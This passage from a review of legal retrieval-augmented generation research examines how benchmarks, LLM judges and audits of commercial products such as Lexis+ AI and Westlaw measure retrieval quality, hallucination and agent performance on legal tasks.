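The last row is a sensible choice. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's embedding model, at least 25 answers were correct even though the search had missed the marked passage. The rule counts at least 21 of them as successes because other retrieved text supported them.

The first row is less helpful to a developer deciding what to fix. If the search misses the passage and the generator then makes something up, the rule records a hallucination and not a retrieval error, even though a better search might have prevented it. Results from the same study suggest that this happens, since the hallucination rate was 4% with Kanon 2, 8.5% with OpenAI's embedding model and 13% with Google's. Butler and Butler acknowledge that poor retrieval can lead to hallucinations, but their categories do not separate those cases from other hallucinations.

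"Retrieval error" can also be the wrong diagnosis when the search missed the passage and the answer was wrong, because the generator might have misread the passage even if it had received it. Running the same questions in the oracle condition would settle this, but Butler and Butler don't report doing so. They also claim that retrieval failures cause most hallucinations in production legal systems, although they tested only six versions of a basic system with default settings, and no commercial product.

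Kim and Lee instead asked a language model to name the cause of each wrong answer. GPT-4o classified 71–73% of its own errors as misinterpreting the law, 26–28% as incorrect retrieval, and under 1% as telling users what they wanted to hear. Kim and Lee conclude that better retrieval alone would not fix GPT-4o's main weakness.

This evidence is weak because the judge was given the question and the two answers, but not the search results, and had to infer from the answer alone whether the search had failed. The search seems to have failed often, since for 52–56% of complaints, none of the laws the official had cited appeared among the first 200 results. Under Butler and Butler's rule, a wrong answer to one of these complaints would be a retrieval error as long as the retrieved text supported it. One study could therefore classify most of a set of wrong answers as "interpretation" errors, while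 the other classified most of the same set as "retrieval" errors.

### Whether better retrieval scores mean better answers

Kim and Lee report a paradox: finding more of the relevant laws went with worse answers, while ranking them better went with better answers. Their systems fetched 200 chunks, reranked them and passed the top 20 to the generator. For each of the 12 combinations of retriever, reranker and generator, they fitted this equation:

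$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{Recall@200} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{nDCG@20}$$

*P* is the probability that an answer is correct, and *P*/(1 − *P*) is the odds. The odds rise with a retrieval score if its β is positive and fall if it is negative. The most striking case was GPT-4o with an embedding model and a fine-tuned reranker, where β₂ was 1.64 and β₁ was −1.30. Raising nDCG@20 from 0 to 1 would multiply the odds of a correct answer by about five, but no realistic improvement is that large. A gain of 0.1 would raise the share of correct answers from 13.8% to about 15.9%.

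The evidence that more retrieval does harm is weak. Kim and Lee fitted the equation for three outcomes (a matching conclusion, a fully correct answer and an incorrect answer), which gives 36 estimates for each retrieval score. Only four of the 36 estimates for Recall@200 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two. For fully correct answers, four of the 12 estimates were positive. The evidence on ranking is stronger, with 18 of 36 estimates significant.

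Kim and Lee attribute the paradox to too many documents overwhelming the generator. This cannot be the reason, because the generator always received 20 passages. A law ranked 150th after reranking raises Recall@200 but never reaches the generator. Each equation also compares different complaints within a single system, so it cannot show what would happen if a developer installed a better retriever. A complaint may be hard to answer even when its laws are easy to find.

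Comparing the systems directly does not support the claim about ranking either. Fine-tuning the reranker helped most with BM25, raising nDCG@20 from 0.14 to 0.21. Yet the share of correct answers fell from 13.8% to 13.4% with GPT-4o, and from 14.4% to 12.3% with the Korean model EXAONE-3.5. The GPT-4o drop is well within the margin of error of about two points either way. All six GPT-4o systems scored between 12.5% and 13.8%, which is too close to rank them from this experiment.

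The number of questions is also uncertain. GPT-4o's printed percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 1,039, but they all do out of 1,303. That is close to 1,306, the number of complaints Kim and Lee had before their last filter. The filter removed complaints that named a law, referred to attachments or had very short replies. The answer scores may therefore include complaints that the filter was meant to exclude.

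Retrieval scores were more informative in the housing experiment. Zheng and colleagues point out that if the marked passage adds at most 20 points to accuracy, finding it for another 10% of questions can add only about two. The same reasoning gives a prediction for each retriever:

$$\text{predicted accuracy} = A_0 + r \times (A_1 - A_0)$$

*A₀* is accuracy without a passage, *A₁* is accuracy with the marked passage, and *r* is the share of questions for which a marked passage ranked first. With Llama 3 8B, *A₀* is 58.8% and *A₁* is 75.3%. The predictions below apply this formula to the published figures.

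| Retriever | Marked statute in first place | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-small | 9.0% | 60.3% | 67.6% |
| E5-base | 13.6% | 61.0% | 68.1% |
| BM25 | 14.7% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| E5-large | 16.1% | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| E5-Mistral | 25.4% | 63.0% | 70.3% |

Actual accuracy was about seven points above the prediction for every retriever, so the formula predicts the differences between retrievers well but leaves out a benefit that all of them provided. That benefit must have come from statutes that annotators had not marked. Some of these statutes may have contained the answer, while others may have helped only in the way that GPT-3.5's text did.

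The pattern did not hold when Zheng and colleagues added text generated by GPT-3.5 to the search query. All five retrievers then ranked a marked statute first more often, but accuracy fell slightly for four of them. With E5-Mistral, the share of questions with a marked statute ranked first rose from 25% to 30%, while accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.0%. The drop may be partly due to chance, but the better retrieval score clearly did not come with higher accuracy.

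Retrieval scores can also mislead developers looking for a system's weak spots. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the system built on Gemma models had its lowest recall on questions from British Columbia (35%, compared with 44–46% elsewhere) but its highest answer accuracy (54%, compared with 46–50%). This could be because the list of relevant decisions was incomplete and the search found good ones that were not on it.

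Large differences in retrieval are a better guide to answer correctness than small ones. On Legal RAG Bench, Kanon 2 found the marked passage for 34 more questions than OpenAI's model, and average correctness was 17.5 points higher with Kanon 2. But Butler and Butler overstate the effect of retrieval when they write that it "sets the ceiling" on performance, because in all six of their systems the share of correct answers was 7 to 25 points higher than the share of marked passages found.

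A generator can also receive the right passage and use a different one. *Legal-DC* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 2,475 questions on Chinese business law, scores this step separately. It measures how often the model selects the right passage when that passage is among the first five results. The paper reports that irrelevant results can lead models to cite the wrong law. The same measure could have shown whether extra documents distracted the generator in the Korean experiment.

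### Language models as judges

Zheng and colleagues needed only an answer key for grading. The other four teams used language models to grade written answers, and the quality of the grading varied.

Butler and Butler used GPT-5.2 as the judge, although it was also one of the generators they tested. They report that an internal review found its verdicts 99% accurate, and they credit this to clear instructions and simple yes/no decisions. The figure is plausible for short questions with one right answer, but it comes from the benchmark's own builders.

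Kim and Lee had GPT-4o compare each answer with the official's reply twice, swapping the order of the two texts. They classified an answer as inconclusive if the verdicts differed. This happened with 43–46% of GPT-4o's answers when it had documents, and with about 61% of EXAONE's. By their definition, an inconclusive result means that the judge's verdict changed when the order changed, but Kim and Lee take EXAONE's high rate as a sign that the model gives ambiguous answers when it is uncertain.

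The inconclusive cases make retrieval look more useful than it was. With documents, the share of EXAONE's answers judged incorrect fell from 58.6% to 24–28%, but the share judged correct rose only from 9.5% to 11–14%, while inconclusive verdicts rose from 32% to 60–61%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from answers that the judge could not grade consistently. The share of answers that reached the same conclusion as the official fell from 20.6% to 14–18%.

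A judge can also be too strict. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 20–29% of claims as unsupported by the retrieved documents. The researchers checked two samples of 25 of these claims and found that the label was wrong for about 40% of one sample and 60% of the other, usually because the claim introduced the topic or summarised several decisions. The remaining claims contained real errors. One answer changed a strict "shall not" to "may not", and another attributed a British Columbia decision to the courts of Yukon. A third contradicted the cited document, which stated that legal privilege prevented a disclosure.

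A contradiction like this is the most dangerous kind of unsupported claim, and automatic checkers may be poor at recognising it. Das and colleagues had a legal expert label 838 claims as supported by the legal text, contradicted by it or neither. They tested RefChecker, a claim-checking program, with a GPT-4 model from 2023. It found one of the seven contradictions in the GDPR set and raised about 37 false alarms, for an F1 of 4.4%. It found eight of the 24 in the French set and raised 25 false alarms, for an F1 of 28.1%. Seven cases are too few to estimate how many contradictions the program would usually miss, but the false alarms show that its "contradiction" label is unreliable.

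This weakness has little effect on the answer scores in the same study, because they depend only on whether a text supports a claim. A contradicted claim and an unmentioned one both count as unsupported. The scores are more vulnerable to missed support, and the checker missed 27% of the GDPR claims that the expert considered supported. Overall, it accepted about 57% of the claims, while the expert accepted 65%, so the reported levels of support may be too low.

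The program's ability to split answers into claims is also uncertain. Das and colleagues report that 98% of the GDPR claims it extracted were valid (452 of 461). But their dataset description lists 453 valid claims out of 520, which is 87%.

### Why the best retriever changes between studies

Das and colleagues conclude that BM25 consistently beats an embedding model on legal text, while Zhao and colleagues found BM25 far behind. The studies below use different measures, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

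| Test | Who wrote the questions | Measure | BM25 | Embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues, GDPR | GPT-4, from the regulation | Reference claims found in 10 chunks | 82–86% | 65–67% |
| Zheng and colleagues, housing law | Legal researchers | At least one marked statute in 10 results | 41% | 65% |
| Zheng and colleagues, bar exam | Professional exam writers | Marked passage in 10 results | 5% | 15% |
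| Kim and Lee | Members of the public | Cited laws found in 200 results | 29% | 32% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, imitating laypeople and lawyers | Marked decisions found in 10 results | 19% | 46% |

The first three rows use the same embedding model, E5-Mistral. It lost to BM25 on the GDPR test and clearly beat it on both American tests, so the difference in results must come from the tests.

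Question style probably explains much of this, since BM25 matches words. GPT-4 wrote the GDPR questions from the regulation itself and probably reused many of its terms. On a scale from 0 to 1, Zheng and colleagues found an average word overlap of 0.07 between bar exam questions and their marked passages, and 0.09 for housing law. Two earlier tests that use citations as labels, COLIEE and CLERC, averaged 0.27 and 0.26. On both, BM25 beat E5-large, a smaller model from the same family as E5-Mistral. The Canadian questions describe a problem without quoting the decision that answers it, and half are written to imitate people with no legal training.

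The corpora also differ. The GDPR is a single regulation that uses its defined terms consistently, so a keyword like "controller" leads to relevant articles. The Canadian decisions in Zhao and colleagues' corpus average 7,550 words, and many decisions on different issues share the same vocabulary. The scoring may also have helped Das and colleagues' results, because they gave credit for any chunk that supported a reference claim, while Zhao and colleagues counted only decisions on a list that later proved incomplete.

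BM25's lead in Das and colleagues' study is clear only in English. On the French civil code, BM25 found about 65% of the reference claims in the runs with Llama and Mixtral, and about 91% in the runs with GPT-4o and GPT-5. The generator plays no part in this search, so the figures should be nearly equal, as they are for E5-Mistral (79–81%). Something else must have changed between the runs, and until the cause is known, the French results do not show which retriever is better.

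The results for Kanon 2 are just as inconsistent. The figures below are recall@10 without a reranker in Zhao and colleagues' Canadian tests.

| Chunk size | Kanon 2 | Gemini Embedding 001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 characters | 32.9% | 34.3% |
| 4,096 characters | 33.6% | 37.8% |
| 8,192 characters | 35.2% | 41.3% |

Kanon 2 led Google's model by 33 points on Legal RAG Bench but trailed it slightly on the Canadian questions. Chunk size may have contributed, because the gap was narrowest with the shortest chunks, and Legal RAG Bench also uses short passages. But Kanon 2 had no lead at any chunk size on the Canadian questions, so this is at most part of the explanation. The tasks also differed. For Legal RAG Bench, Butler and Butler picked a passage from a legal guide and wrote a question that needed it, avoiding its wording as far as they could. A Canadian question has six marked decisions on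 average, most of them long accounts of other people's disputes.

The builders' commercial interest may have affected the results even if they did not intend to cheat, because a company that designs both a model and a test is likely to build the same idea of good legal search into both.

### How far the evidence goes

The most consistent result is that giving models the right text helps, as Zheng and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both found. Models still made many mistakes when given the marked passage, and the best score on the bar exam with that passage was only 69%.

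That limit probably reflects the age and size of the generators. Both teams that ran an oracle condition used small or older models. Butler and Butler tested the strongest generators in these experiments, which answered 93% and 95% of questions correctly when paired with Kanon 2. If current models rarely misread the passages they receive, a larger share of the remaining errors will come from searches that miss the right passage. Results on Legal RAG Bench suggest this, but the benchmark has only 100 questions from one area of law.

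None of the five teams tested current generators on the same questions twice, once with real search results and once with the reference passages. That experiment would show how many of the generators' errors better search could prevent. Butler and Butler have already published the reference passage for each of their questions, so the experiment would take only one more run per generator on their benchmark.

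## Audits of commercial legal research products

People outside LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters can't swap the retriever in the research products those companies sell to lawyers, or give the generator the right passage, as researchers can with a system they built themselves. An outside tester can only type in a question and get an answer with citations. They can then check whether the answer is right and whether the cited documents exist, support the answer and are still good law. They can also count refusals and ask the same question twice.

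Magesh and colleagues found that the three products they audited listed the documents the search had returned, but not which parts of them reached the generator. Even with this list, a tester can't calculate recall, because nobody has marked every relevant document in databases this large.

### Lexis and Westlaw in 2024

By early 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were advertising retrieval as a solution to hallucination. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues found no published evidence for these claims, so they assembled 202 questions to test them.

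| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Bar exam questions, or what a court decided in a case |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Must employers in the Sixth Circuit accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| False premise | 22 | Find a case in which a pedestrian committed theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case? |

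Magesh and colleagues copied 20 of their questions from LegalBench's rule-recall task and 20 from a bar exam course. They preregistered the study, filing the questions publicly before running them, so that they couldn't pick the ones the products happened to get wrong. They made two small exceptions, trying one question in advance and rewording a few others during the test to get more factual answers. The hallucination rates were substantially the same without the reworded questions.

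Three people graded the answers by hand. They marked an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, incomplete if it was a refusal or a correct answer without citations, and accurate otherwise. A fourth person regraded 48 answers using only the written criteria and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

| Product | What it searches | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
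|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | Cases, statutes, rules and commentary | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Cases, statutes, regulations and editors' notes | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | Guidance by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 words |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a database, so retrieval probably helped, but it did not eliminate hallucinations. Ask Practical Law AI matched the hallucination rate of Lexis+ AI mainly because it answered so few questions. Of its complete answers, 46% were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

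Westlaw's longer answers also gave it more opportunities for error, since one false statement makes the whole answer incorrect. If Lexis+ AI wrote 350-word answers with the same error rate per word, its hallucination rate would rise from 17% to about 26%. By this rough calculation, length could explain about half the gap between the two products.

### Tracing a wrong answer from its citations

Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real decision from a federal court in Virginia. The citation is "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense that LexisNexis appears to use, because it links to a real document.

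Judge Brinkema wrote the decision, which concerns an earlier ruling by a Judge Ellis. It is hardly notable, since it is unpublished and only one unrelated case has cited it. The search probably returned it because the plaintiff's name was William Luther and the word "judge" appears nine times in about 900 words. The generator then attributed the decision to an invented judge.

Either the search or the generator could have prevented the mistake. A search by author would have found no opinions by a Judge Wilgarten, and a more accurate generator would have identified someone else as the author of this one. The error therefore can't be attributed to just one of them, even after reading the document.

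Magesh and colleagues looked for likely causes of each hallucination in the same way, and often assigned more than one:

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with a false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

In an example of poor retrieval, Lexis+ AI was asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, and relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. In an example of faulty reasoning, Westlaw reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in the online game *Second Life*, but the cited passage only described an announcement by the game's maker, the defendant.

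An authority is inapplicable if it comes from the wrong jurisdiction or court, concerns the wrong statute, or is no longer good law. When asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI cited a case on deadlines in the tax court. The excerpt that reached the generator may not have shown that the case was about tax, or the generator may have failed to use that information. Magesh and colleagues could not tell which, because they could not see the excerpt. Butler and Butler ran their own system, so they could inspect the retrieved passages before classifying an error.

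The table suggests that LexisNexis had more to gain from better search and Thomson Reuters from better reading, at least in Westlaw. But these are informed judgments about small numbers of answers, since a 17% hallucination rate is only about 34 of the 202 questions.

Citations may also fail to show which sources the generator used. Westlaw sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. When asked about the equity clean-up doctrine, which lets a court decide related legal issues along with equitable ones, it added an exception with no citation. The wording came from a Missouri decision, listed among the search results, that a higher court had overruled on that point. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw wrote its answer first, then added citations and left out any case that its own database flagged as bad law. If so, the claims left without citations were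 the ones a lawyer most needed to check.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, tested Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI but not its Westlaw tool, and the company objected. In Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial*, Emily Colbert, who ran Ask Practical Law AI, wrote that her team had designed it to decline questions outside Practical Law's own guidance. This fairly explains the tool's many incomplete answers. However, Thomson Reuters had refused three requests from Magesh and colleagues for access to the Westlaw tool.

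Thomson Reuters granted access to Westlaw around the time of publication, and the researchers ran their questions on it between May 23 and 27. Artificial Lawyer's *Problematic Stanford GenAI Study Takes Aim at Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis* (2024) reports that one critic had already tried a single question on Westlaw and received the right answer. On the full set, Westlaw gave twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, but also hallucinated almost twice as often. The objection to testing Ask Practical Law AI instead of Westlaw was reasonable, but the results from Westlaw, which the company had recommended, did not support the claim of "nearly zero" hallucinations.

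Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Both figures could be right, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and acknowledge that their rates are not estimates for everyday use. Only the vendors know what their customers usually ask, and a lawyer cannot check the 90% figure without the test questions and the definition of accuracy. Magesh and colleagues, by contrast, released half of their questions and kept the rest for future tests.

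LexisNexis told Lerner, a reporter for Law360 Pulse, that the researchers had not contacted it before the study and that its own research showed a lower hallucination rate. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, published on its website, the company presented the first version of the study as evidence that Lexis+ AI significantly outperformed Ask Practical Law AI.

The rates of 17% to 33% describe products from spring 2024 and should not be used to choose between today's products. Magesh and colleagues saw answers change even during the study, especially those of Lexis+ AI, and LexisNexis released a second-generation version soon afterwards. Lawyers can now also reach legal products through general chatbots. Ambrogi (2026) reports in *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal* that in September 2026 OpenAI released Astra for Law, a version of GPT-6 for legal work,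 and announced 26 ChatGPT plugins from legal technology companies.

### Surveys of state law

A later audit, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), tested newer features from the same two companies. Westlaw and Lexis both advertise AI surveys of how a rule varies across all 50 states, which lawyers often need to know. The researchers tested these surveys with 1,647 yes/no questions about unemployment insurance. The correct answers came from tables that attorneys at the US Department of Labor take more than six months to compile. For comparison, the researchers also ran STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped build.

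In the table below, precision is the share of a system's "yes" answers that match the official tables, and recall is the share of the official "yes" answers that the system also gave.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Westlaw AI reported far too often that a state had the law in question, while Lexis+ AI missed most of the states that did. A lawyer using Westlaw AI would have to remove many wrong states from the results, but one using Lexis+ AI would have no list of the missing states to check.

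The products' interfaces caused part of the problem. Westlaw AI accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanations that came with the questions. Lexis+ AI accepted 5,000 characters, but its answers depended on how many states it searched at once. On 24 test questions, 12 answers changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. Testing only the retrievers and generators would have missed both problems, which come from how the companies built the products around those parts.

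One question was whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from someone's unemployment benefits. Westlaw AI wrongly answered "yes" for 20 states, often after misreading laws on child support. Those states had no such statute for a search to find, so the errors can be traced to the generator, which should have rejected the related laws. The states that Lexis+ AI missed are harder to explain, because either the search failed to return the statute or the generator failed to recognise it. The team could explain many of STARA's misses, such as those caused by keyword filters that excluded unusual wording, but only because they had set the filters themselves.

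The official tables were also incomplete. Afane and colleagues checked all 181 questions for which STARA answered "yes" and the tables listed "no", and found that STARA was right on 135 of them. Correcting these raised its accuracy to 92%. They did not recheck the commercial products in full, so this figure is not comparable with those products' 58% and 64%. In a partial check, 5 of 47 apparent false alarms from Westlaw AI and 3 of 8 from Lexis+ AI were correct. A full correction could lower the score of Lexis+ AI, because some of its "no" answers were counted as correct where the tables had missed a law.

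Another comparison in the paper is less reliable. Afane and colleagues write that answering "yes" to every question would produce an F1 of 73%, well above Westlaw AI's 64%, but their own results table lists 67% for that strategy. The published error counts imply that only 40–45% of the official answers are "yes", which would put its F1 at roughly 57–62%. Westlaw AI may therefore have done slightly better than answering "yes" every time.

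### The Vals reports

The company Vals AI tests products with their makers' permission. Its first Vals Legal AI Report, in February 2025, covered products from Harvey, Thomson Reuters, vLex and Vecflow, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Most of the report's seven tasks, such as summarising a document or answering questions about it, involved reading rather than legal research.

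Vals AI's dedicated legal research report, *VLAIR* (October 2025), compared three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers from a US firm. The lawyers could use any research tool except generative AI. Six large law firms helped create the 200 questions, with reference answers and sources. Vals AI later dropped one question because of an error. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

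| Part of the score | Weight | Requirement for full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | Correct, with no misinterpretation and at most minor omissions |
| Authoritativeness | 40% | Cites the sources in the reference answer |
| Appropriateness | 10% | Clear enough to send to a colleague or client |

The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT's accuracy was 80%, the same as the average for the legal products. The legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on average for authoritativeness, which Vals AI attributes to their proprietary databases.

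The lawyers' score partly reflects their shorter answers, which left out points that the reference answers contained. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofits, they scored 18% because they cited the statute and one case but did not explain the exceptions. The AI products scored 80–100%.

Another question asked what remedies California law offers if a "sponsor" sells through an "unlicensed broker". The lawyers understood that it was about selling securities and scored 100%. The AI products, which scored between 3% and 80%, treated it as a real estate question, missed the right provisions, or both. A system that misinterprets the question will probably search for the wrong law, however good its database is.

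Vals AI also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of questions, by an average of 31 points, and that when the lawyers won, they led by an average of 9 points. These figures imply an overall gap of at least 21 points, but the reported gap is only five to nine. The figures may come from different comparisons, such as the best AI answer against the lawyers' answer. Until Vals AI explains the difference, the overall scores are safer to rely on.

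The authoritativeness score comes closer to measuring search than most audits do, because full marks require specific sources. It still cannot show whether a product failed to find a source or found it and did not cite it. The questions also narrowed the search with instructions such as "Search California primary law to answer this question." Vals AI acknowledges that this may not have fully tested how well the products find sources. In 18 cases, a product reported that it could not find the right documents. These reports are rare direct evidence of a failed search, although ChatGPT sometimes still earned partial marks by answering from memory.

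Voluntary participation makes the results less useful to most buyers. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders are missing. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). A vendor with a poor score has an obvious reason to withdraw, so the published range of 74–78% may be higher than the range for all the products tested. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

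Because it had the vendors' permission, Vals AI could submit most questions automatically, and it ran each one at least three times per product to reduce random variation. Magesh and colleagues had to paste each question into a chat window because LexisNexis's terms prohibit automated access.

### How students work with the tools

A lawyer may catch a product's mistakes or introduce new ones, so the quality of the product's answers does not determine the quality of the finished work. Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomised trial in which law students completed six legal tasks with Vincent AI (vLex's retrieval-based product), with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI.

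Both o1-preview and Vincent AI improved the quality of the students' work. Students who used o1-preview also submitted some hallucinated material, while those who used Vincent AI, which is retrieval-based, submitted about as much of it as students without AI. This suggests that a retrieval-based tool can help without adding hallucinations, but it doesn't prove that retrieval made the difference, because the two tools also differed in other ways.

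### Singapore and local referrals

Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* describes an independent test of LawNet AI, a research tool from the Singapore Academy of Law. The test was part of a programme led by a Singapore government agency, and it looked for incorrect answers, unsupported claims and missing legal qualifications.

A separate Singapore legal AI benchmark compares LawNet AI with other products. An anonymous forum post, *Found a benchmark report on GPT sol, Harvey and Lucio AI*, quotes scores of 39.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 27.5% for the legal product Lucio and 7.8% for Harvey. The post does not describe the questions or explain the scoring. The low scores could reflect poor answers, strict grading or a lack of access to Singapore's case law, so they are not a sound way to rank the products.

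For people without a lawyer, a useful answer often includes where to get help. Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 AI models on this in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026). NextLadder had invested in Vals AI that August, according to Sacra's *Vals AI*. The published results cover 252 scenarios in six US states. GPT-5 played a person with a legal problem, and the models could search the web and ask questions. An automated grader checked each conversation against criteria written by experts.

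The models met 78–87% of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30–50% when they had to identify a specific service, such as a local legal aid group. Most models often recommended a national directory instead, leaving users to work out which organisation covers their area. Qwen 3.8 Max had the best overall score, 76.37%, which was below the 80% that Vals AI set as the threshold for a dependable first contact.

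A model has to look up facts like the name of a local office, so the low referral scores may come from failed searches. A model might also have found the office but chosen a national directory as the safer recommendation. Checking the searches in each conversation would show which happened. If the office was in the results, better instructions might be enough to fix the problem.

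## Tests of agents that run their own searches

An agent is a language model that chooses its own next step. It can write a query, open a document, follow a cross-reference to another section, search again, or stop and answer. At each turn, the agent in *Legal-R1* chooses whether to look for a statute, look for a precedent, or stop.

An agent can recover from a poor first search. *LegalMALR* (2026), which describes a system for finding Chinese statutes, gives an example in which the first query missed some relevant statutes and a reworded query found the rest. The researchers calculated recall after each query, but the system had no access to those figures. Like the lawyers Blair and Maron studied in 1985, an agent must decide whether it has found enough without knowing how many relevant documents exist.

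Recall@k and nDCG@k score a single ranked list. An agent that runs ten searches produces ten lists, and it may find the reference clause by opening a contract and reading further. Researchers can still measure how much of the material marked as relevant the agent collected in total. *Enhancing Judgment Document Generation via Agentic Legal Information Collection and Rubric-Guided Optimization* (2026) reports that an agent collecting statutes and precedents had significantly higher recall than keyword search or an embedding model.

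*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) sorts defenders' queries by the kind of search they require and finds that most need only an embedding model, not an agent.

### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

Harvey released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks from 24 practice areas, each written as a request from a law firm partner to an associate. The instructions average 50 words. The agent also receives a closed set of documents, such as contracts, emails and firm templates, and must work out which ones matter.

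One task concerns the $458 million purchase of a fictional company, Crestview Software Solutions. The agent must write a memo on change-of-control clauses, which give the other party to a contract certain rights if the company is sold. The files include eight important contracts and other papers that may be irrelevant, such as an annual report. The task's builders planted nine legal issues in the files and wrote 57 pass/fail criteria. One criterion is whether the memo reports that the "Pinnacle" licence stops being exclusive after a change of control.

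Language models grade the memo, and the agent is counted as completing the task only if the memo meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missing risk could change the terms of the deal.

LAB scores only the finished work. An agent that misses a contract will usually lose marks, and some criteria cover citations, but none covers which files the agent opened. If the memo omits the Pinnacle licence, the agent may never have opened the file, or it may have opened it and overlooked the clause.

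LAB is also a fairly easy test of search. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) runs it without internet access and gives agents tools for handling files, but no search index. The command line and the file reader account for 93% of tool calls, and the dedicated text-search tool for 0.3%. A public example of a change-of-control task has about 20 files, so an agent can open all of them, which it could not do with a database of case law.

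On November 19, 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's ranking. It completed 27.08% of 120 unpublished tasks and met 96.30% of the criteria. LAB tasks average about 60 criteria, so the model misses about two per task on average. If the misses were spread at random, it would meet every criterion on only about 10% of tasks, so they are probably concentrated in certain tasks.

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds a check of the finished work against the task's documents. Errors found by this check count as hallucinations, and a task scores zero if one would mislead a reader on an important point. Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, the most of any model in the top 15, but averaged 1.68 hallucinations per task and scored 8.9%. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 met 94.4%, averaged 0.03 hallucinations and came first with 20.8%. The check catches false statements about the documents,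 but it cannot show that the agent skipped a file.

Astra for Law, which has a built-in legal search index, beat the general model GPT-6.2 Astra by 5.8 points, or about seven tasks out of 120. This is weak evidence that the index helped.

### Credit for intermediate steps

*LegalAgentBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, gives agents partial credit for intermediate steps. It has 300 tasks in Chinese and provides 37 tools for searching 14 databases and three text collections. In one task, the agent receives a company's registration code and has to total the sums in court cases that restricted the company's spending. It must look up the company's name, find the four cases and add the amounts, which come to 3,546,224 yuan.

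Each task has keywords for the final answer and usually some for the intermediate steps. The success rate is the share of the answer keywords that appear in the agent's output. The progress rate counts both kinds:

$$\text{progress rate} = \frac{\text{answer and intermediate keywords in the output}}{\text{all answer and intermediate keywords}}$$

Suppose the keywords for this task are the company's name and the total. An agent that names the company but adds up the amounts incorrectly has a success rate of 0% and a progress rate of 50%, which is reasonable partial credit. But an agent that reports only the correct total also has a progress rate of 50%, even if it completed every step, because the progress rate measures what the agent mentions, not which records it opened.

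GPT-4o had the highest success rate, 79.08%. It scored 93% on one-step tasks and 61% on five-step tasks. GLM-4-Plus had a lower success rate but a higher progress rate, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign that it completed more of the intermediate steps. The higher progress rate may also simply reflect fuller explanations of its steps.

### Agents that research US law

LAB supplies the documents, but a lawyer doing research has to find them. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' ability to do this with 413 questions written by practising attorneys. Agents could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court decisions, for up to three hours per question. To pass, an answer had to meet every criterion, including citing the authorities the attorneys considered necessary. It also failed if any web address it cited was invalid or did not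 lead to the authority claimed.

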